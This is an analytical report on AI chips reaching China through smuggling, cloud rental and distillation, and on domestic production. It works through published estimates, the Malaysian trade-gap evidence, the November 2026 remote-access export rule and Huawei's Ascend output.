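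The customs campaign protects the market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, but it does not prove that Beijing opposes every diverted chip. Officials could let through a shipment for a favoured laboratory while seizing one meant for a Shenzhen reseller. They seem to have tolerated the trade in the years before October 2025, when they could see the goods, collected duty on them and let them pass. Since then, the public evidence suggests that the state wants to control which foreign chips come in and who gets them.

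## How to estimate the number of smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Published estimates of the total by the end of 2025 have 90 per cent intervals that together run from about 190,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A 90 per cent interval is the range that the estimator thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but it doesn't know where they all are because so many resellers handle them. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Super Micro case, they allegedly used replicas. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by *The Information*, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines when they heard an inspector was coming.

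Trade records reveal very little of the smuggling. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total (C4ADS 2026). In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a single front company sent goods worth 38 times as much to China in a few weeks.

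Analysts therefore estimate the total indirectly. They can add up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, then correct for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They can also count the sellers in China and multiply by the average number of chips each one sells. The two methods should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user. Epoch AI used both in its April 2026 report.

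### Adding up the allegations

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai order that Nvidia and Super Micro reported. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost 90% of the total computing power.

The total in H100-equivalents depends heavily on which chips the servers contained. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes 50,000 missing chips, of which 80 per cent were B200s:

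40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 = 110,000

If they had all been H100s, the same missing chips would count as 50,000.

The number of missing chips is also in dispute. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's auditors found only about 86,000, leaving a gap of about 50,000. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Public accounts of the December indictment do not include an alternative to the 50,000 figure.

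### Correcting for what is false and what is missing

The simplest correction uses two numbers from Epoch AI. It assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate, and that about 24.5 per cent of smuggling has come to light. That gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100-equivalents

Dividing by 0.245 amounts to assuming that for every smuggled chip the public knows about, there are about three more that it doesn't.

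The model's median from the diversion side is much lower, about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference comes from discounting individual cases. The Super Micro indictment gives a value only for the spring 2025 shipments, but it says that most of what the front company ordered went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips.

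Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With the 30,000 from the other cases, the total falls from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same correction then gives

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 625,000

This accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 920,000 and 530,000. The rest probably comes from doubts about the smaller cases and from the way the simulation combines lopsided ranges.

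The detection rate matters more than any of these discounts:

| Share of smuggling detected | Without case discounts | With case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 625,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The table includes both 60 and 80 per cent because Epoch AI's report gives two different upper bounds for the detection rate. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The model probably used the footnote's range. Modellers often describe uncertain quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which half the median is as likely as double. Its median is the square root of the two bounds multiplied together, which is 24.5 per cent for bounds of 10 and 60 per cent, as in the footnote, but 28 per cent for 10 and 80.

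No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI used research on other offences, which puts detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the records.

That argument is reasonable, but the rate could be wrong in either direction. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If so, a multiplier of four is too high for a total that consists mostly of two very large cases. But prosecutions come late, and other schemes from 2024 and 2025 may still be under investigation. In that case, the share detected by April 2026 was lower than the share that will eventually be detected.

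Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That confidence depends on the evidence from sellers in China, because the interval from the diversion evidence alone starts at 180,000.

### Counting the sellers

Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and some talk to journalists. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

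Epoch AI turned these reports into ranges, following the model behind CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the study for the Center for a New American Security cited earlier for its findings on enforcement. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, measured in ratios, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

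75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some end users arrange their own imports instead of buying from these sellers. The model assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the market, and dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 143,000 for 2024. A full simulation gives a higher total, because a few very large sellers raise the average well above what a typical seller handles.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because journalists had published less about the market. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when Chinese companies could not get licensed H20s. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million of it through a reseller called Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

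The resale side of the model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because the model multiplies two very uncertain numbers. Sellers may also exaggerate to impress customers, or advertise chips they would have to buy from another seller who is offering the same stock.

Adding the *Financial Times*' $1 billion to the diversion cases would risk counting some servers twice. The newspaper's reporting covers some of the same weeks as the Super Micro indictment, and it named Super Micro's servers as popular with resellers.

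### Combining the two

Epoch AI combines the two results into a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the diversion side has more weight, because the model averages individual draws from the two sides rather than their medians. The draws come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result.

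Suppose that each of the two methods gives 200,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million with equal probability. The median of each is 500,000. One draw from each makes nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 700,000, because a low draw and a high draw average to more than 500,000. The chance of getting 1.2 million falls from one in three to one in nine, as does the chance of getting 200,000.

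The combined interval is therefore narrower than either of the originals. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two methods had unrelated errors, but some of their errors are shared. Both methods depend on what journalists chose to investigate and on similar guesses about the mix of chips, and both include the same five small cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

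Since 30 April 2026 Epoch AI has included the smuggled chips in its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Adding 660,000 to a later total for China from that source would count them twice.

### The other two estimates

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model had two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up cloud companies that can place large orders, and send part of what they buy to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

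*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, takes its 2024 figure of 140,000 from CNAS. It adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 from a similar simulation, for a total of 452,000. The Super Micro indictment alone raised the 2025 median by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, which must be a mistake, because the indictment came in March 2026.

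| Median, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The CNAS figure is lower here than its 140,000 chips because its model assumes that about a third were A100s, an older and slower chip. ChinaTalk counts every one as an H100. For 2025 Epoch AI comes out higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. (Its two yearly medians don't add up to its total, because medians of lopsided ranges generally don't.)

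The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result as an input, and the resale half of the Epoch AI model uses the CNAS assumptions about sellers. All three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and the two later estimates also rely on the same indictment. If the sellers who spoke to reporters in 2024 were unusually large, all three estimates are too high. The diversion half of the Epoch AI model is the most independent part, and its median of 530,000 is closer to ChinaTalk's total than the model's blended figure is.

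Estimates are also easy to confuse because they use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is close to both Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which measure computing power.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. Two governments normally record each international shipment, one as an export and the other as an import, and analysts can compare the totals. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* did this for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

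Smuggling could produce a gap like this, because smugglers have a reason to lie about goods leaving Malaysia but much less reason to lie when they arrive in China, where customs reportedly let the chips in for most of this period. Malaysian seizures show the kind of false declaration that would remove a server from the export figures. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment labelled as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another Asian destination that officials did not name.

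Legal trade can also produce a mismatch between import and export records. Customs offices usually attribute imports to the country where the goods were made, whereas exporters report the destination they know about. If a factory in Malaysia ships ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them to a mainland company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a report that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling racks there since 2023.

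The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as parts. Import values normally include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. Freight, insurance and timing have far too small an effect to make one country's figure six times the other's. Goods passing through Hong Kong or Singapore, however, could explain a large part of the gap.

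Unit values would help separate the explanations. A server with eight controlled GPUs costs many times as much as an ordinary one, so smuggling becomes much more likely if the missing exports are a small number of very expensive machines. It would also point to smuggling if the gap was small before 2024, or if Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong were too low to explain it.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, at the prices and chip mix that Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of the 660,000 estimate, a plausible share for one important route, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Adding it to the other estimates could count some chips twice, because those estimates may already include chips that went through Malaysia.

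### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia's public position was that its chips were not being smuggled. In 2025 Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to a Reuters report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). That is a fair point about a system that fills a whole rack, but it has little bearing on the eight-GPU servers in most of the American cases.

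On 1 December 2026 Huang privately told House committees that chips had been diverted to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later he publicly conceded that smuggling had probably happened, but insisted that Nvidia had never intentionally diverted its technology and had complied with export law, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). None of these statements includes an estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

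In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, Nvidia also argues that smuggling is a "nonstarter" because Nvidia provides no "service, support, or updates" for smuggled products. This argument is about how useful the chips are, not how many there are. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about large clusters, where faults are frequent, but adds that outside engineers may be able to repair the hardware. If they can't, the H100-equivalents in these estimates overstate the computing power Chinese developers get from the chips.

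### Estimates that reach into 2026

The three models stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, and extending their trend would be risky. Epoch AI notes that smuggling grew in 2025 partly because of the H20 restriction, and that investigators have since broken up several large smuggling operations. The US government has also allowed some H200 sales, although the Chinese government has held most of those chips back.

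A new allegation involves more chips than all twelve Epoch AI cases combined. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. The report relies on two anonymous sources who know the executive, and an unknown number of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

The highest recent estimate comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.2 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, whose eight-chip servers draw about 14 kilowatts, there would be roughly 860,000 of them, equivalent to 2.1 million H100s. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for some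 of the difference from 660,000. If most of the chips were already in China by the end of 2025, the detection rate must be far below 24.5 per cent. With the case discounts above, a total of 1.2 million requires a rate of about 13 per cent.

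## Using American chips and models without importing them

Chinese companies also use American chips in other countries through remote access. A developer in Hangzhou can send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there over the internet and download the result. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes.

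### Renting, leasing and foreign subsidiaries

The simplest arrangement is to rent chips from a cloud company. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, that is equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. To buy the chips for its own data centre, in Japan or in China, Tencent would have needed an American licence, which it almost certainly would not have got.

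A company that needs more computing power can lease most or all of a data centre. The operator uses the tenant's multi-year commitment to borrow money and buy servers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia this way, under contracts of five to seven years. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in the region. The provider may well be American. SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as the largest customer of Oracle, the American software and cloud company. The biggest cluster they share, in Southeast Asia, was expected to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents) in the summer of 2026.

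The contract may also be in the name of a foreign subsidiary. Using a subsidiary does not help a Chinese group buy chips, because the export rules apply to it based on its ultimate parent. But until November 2026 the subsidiary could rent them as freely as anyone else. A local company is also useful for tasks such as hiring staff and paying bills, so its name on a lease is not in itself a sign of concealment.

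Renting gives Chinese developers better chips than they can buy at home. An analyst at Bernstein Research suggests that companies may therefore prefer to keep renting even with H200s on sale in China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Zuhair's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that some have begun negotiating for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. But tenants often share the machines with other customers, depend on someone else's construction schedule, and can lose access if the law changes.

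### What was lawful before November 2026

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or change hands, and renting a chip over a network involves neither. BIS accepted this argument in a January 2009 advisory opinion, concluding that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The operator still had to obtain its chips legally and could not serve sanctioned customers or prohibited military uses.

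Many of the renters are private companies with commercial reasons to rent, but the Carnegie Endowment also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. These entities may not have obtained access. If they signed contracts, the state paid for some of this use, though eleven customers are too few to amount to a national programme.

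### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts with every advanced AI chip in Epoch AI's sales data and removes those that could not be for rent:

| Step | H100-equivalents remaining |
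|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Less sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Less capacity set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

The upper bound of 9 million assumes that Chinese companies were renting every AI chip in the world that was available for rent. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and companies have made public. The range is so wide because neither bound measures how many chips Chinese companies use. King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, and cites a ChinaTalk simulation that came out at about 1 million.

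A sum of published deals misses unpublished ones, but it may also count capacity that customers have ordered and operators have not yet installed. A single contract can also change the total considerably. At its expected size, the ByteDance and Oracle cluster would nearly reach the lower bound without counting Tencent or Alibaba.

ChinaTalk has also estimated how much text Chinese users have AI models produce and how many chips that takes. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, some 800,000 more than the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply China owns, including smuggled chips. Rented chips could account for the difference. But both numbers are uncertain, and an error of 20 per cent in either would change the difference by at least half.

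King also says that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60 per cent. If China rents 670,000 H100-equivalents, that implies a base of about 1.1 million. With a base of 2 million, the same rentals would add about a third. These rented chips are separate from the smuggled ones, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

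A few companies hold most of the missing information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies, led by Google, own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should have to check and record who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Even without a ban, reports from the five companies would greatly narrow King's range.

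### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a data-centre requirement based on who uses the chips and a country requirement based on where they go.

Under the data-centre requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. The requirement also covers later changes of use. If an operator installs chips to serve Malaysian banks and then takes on a large Chinese customer, the operator itself needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. The Bureau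 of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still rent computing power on this scale if it approves.

The country requirement covers controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for its first B300, while Microsoft does not. But the data-centre requirement still applies to Microsoft if its Malaysian data centre provides ByteDance with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

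Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need licences to show a foundry that an advanced chip is not controlled.

The new licence requirement applies to a data centre in Japan or Norway if enough of its capacity serves Chinese companies. Chips bound for China already needed a licence. Some news reports misstate where the new restrictions apply. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, for example, describes them as covering data centres in countries under American arms embargoes.

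### Working the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Newer chips reach it much sooner. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the chip its best score, and for Nvidia's B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 trillion operations a second:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

At eight chips to a server, the new threshold equals 95 servers of H100s or 25 of B300s. Tencent's Japanese contract is almost 50 times the threshold. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries' imports at 790 million TPP each over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. That cap is about 66 times the new threshold.

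It still leaves room for serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. On 758 chips of about the same speed, that would take

2,788,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 153 days

A company that stayed just under the limit could have trained one of the strongest open models of 2024 in five months. Training a leading model of 2026 takes far more computing power, so the limit is an obstacle to building one.

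### Splitting the work

The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore could not stay under the limit by placing 700 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of ten linked buildings, because the buildings would count as one data center with 7,000 chips.

A customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies is harder to deal with. The rule depends on what each operator knows, and no operator exceeds the threshold or can see the other nine contracts. The arrangement works well for inference, because each user's request needs only one site. Training is more difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance links are slow. Methods that exchange results less often make training possible but less efficient. If the customer's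 own software joins the ten sites, the sites may meet the definition of linked data centres without any operator realising it.

The rule also leaves unclear whether BIS would add Chinese customers' computing power together or count each customer separately. Its summary refers to computing power for "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". A cloud company with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would need a licence if BIS combines their usage, but not if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster recommends that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and names the threshold and how computing power is counted towards it as subjects for public comment.

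The country requirement limits splitting in Southeast Asia, where a non-American operator needs a licence for any number of new chips. It has much less effect on chips already there.

### Knowing the customer's ultimate parent

Operators have to examine who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. For a subsidiary of Alibaba, this takes minutes. For a private company in Singapore, an operator would want the shareholder register, the names of the people behind any holding companies, and the name on the bank account that pays the bills. It would also compare these records with the accounts that log in. An operator has good reason to ask where a firm is really headquartered if the firm calls itself Singaporean but its engineers all work from Beijing and a Hangzhou company pays its bills.

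The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so an operator that rents to a reseller, such as a Japanese cloud company, has to ask who the reseller's customers are. It can require their names by contract but can't easily check them. As with server sales, declining to ask is no defence, but a lie backed by documents may still leave the operator without the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

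Some cases are borderline, such as a start-up headquartered in Singapore with Chinese founders and a Chinese investor holding 30 per cent. Its ownership warrants a closer look, but the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The exception for "commercial recommender systems" creates a different problem because it depends on how the customer uses the chips. These systems choose which videos or products to show each person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the largest in the world and also train language models. The same GPUs can do both, and a customer could switch them overnight. Cloud companies usually avoid looking at what customers run, partly to protect trade secrets. Power use and network traffic can reveal a long training run, but only if the operator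 is watching for it.

### The dispute over past deployments

Morrison Foerster points to a disagreement over whether earlier deployments were legal. The answer probably depends on what "for" means in an existing control, which requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. BIS presents the new control as a logical extension of that one. A broad reading of "for" could cover an operator that bought 15,000 chips to fill a single Chinese order, but on a narrow reading the chips were for the operator, which owned and ran them and sold the customer a service.

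The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the narrow reading, at least for ordinary cloud services with many customers. BIS has a stronger case when an operator fits out a building to one Chinese tenant's specifications and leaves the tenant to run it. Which reading is correct matters because an operator could be penalised for a past violation even if it gets a licence by February. Until a court or a published enforcement case settles the question, it would be wrong to describe these contracts as evasion of American law.

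### How governments and companies responded

Beijing objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. This open defense of remote access is stronger evidence of state approval than anything in the smuggling cases, although it doesn't show that the state directs the renting.

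Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi, which gave Beijing a reason to treat it as a bargaining move.

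Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk. Financing had begun to slow before the rule. On 13 November, bankers quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped.

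The Malaysian government has tried to satisfy both sides. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with the US chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry was seeking clarification from Washington before notifying 117 approved projects, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls for more guidance for companies. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

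Anwar's distinction is the reverse of the one in the rule, which exempts American companies from the country requirement and restricts other companies. Malaysia can't make BIS license chips for a Chinese-backed project, but it can decline to help enforce the restrictions. Declining would risk the penalties that BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

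### How distillation works

A developer can also benefit from American computing power without renting chips, by learning from a model that someone else trained on them. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers, which may include worked reasoning or code, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't obtain the stronger model's parameters, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

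DeepSeek measured the benefit in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compared two ways of teaching mathematical reasoning to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on a competition mathematics test after trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 72.6 per cent after training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The experiment was legitimate because R1 was DeepSeek's own model, and companies everywhere make small models this way. The controversy is about distilling a competitor's model against its owner's wishes.

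### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models to build competing ones. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that doesn't answer the charge that companies broke their terms of access.

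Anthropic had made a more specific accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic sees the traffic directly, so it is well placed to detect such a campaign. But it competes with the accused companies and favours tight chip controls, and outsiders can't check how it matched accounts to companies.

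A Chinese model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weaker evidence of distillation, though people online often treat it as proof. The web is full of text that those models wrote, so a developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up even if it has never opened an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Limits on computing power can do little about distillation. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges came to 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That makes 32 billion tokens. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100-equivalent produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour:

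32 billion ÷ 0.8 million = 40,000 hours

This would take a little over two days on the 758 H100s that the November rule allows without a licence. If it were spread over several months and thousands of accounts, it would never come near the threshold. Only the companies that run the models can stop it, by checking who their customers are and looking for suspicious patterns in their questions.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

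An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The volumes fit the more modest view. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 32 billion is about 0.2 per cent of that. Distilled answers can't replace the broad initial training, for which a developer still has to buy, rent or smuggle chips. But they matter more than their volume suggests, because developers use them late in training, when a small amount of very good material can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment.

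The official's claim would be more convincing if Chinese models were strongest where the American models they allegedly copied were strong, and fell behind soon after their developers lost access. A developer that relied mainly on a rival's answers would also have trouble overtaking it. American companies could help test the claim by publishing when they closed the suspicious accounts. Researchers could then compare those dates with the accused companies' later releases.

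## How to estimate how many AI chips China can make

Chips made in China are harder to cut off than smuggled or rented ones, which depend on suppliers outside the country. Chinese factories still use foreign machines, though, and have depended on foreign parts. Estimating how many AI chips China can make mostly means estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, about 700,000 of them from Huawei's Ascend line.

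An Ascend combines compute dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory in one package. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei has 2 million good dies but only 4 million stacks, it can assemble at most 500,000 910Cs, and the other million dies sit in a warehouse. Output depends on the scarcest input:

chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the assembly lines can handle), times the share that survive packaging

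News reports usually cover one input at a time. A report that China will double its 7-nanometre capacity is little help in estimating the number of finished chips if memory is in short supply.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC makes most of China's advanced compute dies. Like every foundry, it uses lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a coated wafer so that other machines can etch the pattern into it. For the finest patterns TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The only company that sells EUV machines, ASML of the Netherlands, has never shipped one to China. SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength. In a single exposure they can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, but a 7-nanometre-class chip needs them about 40 nanometres apart. ("7 nanometre" is a trade name for a generation of processes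 and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

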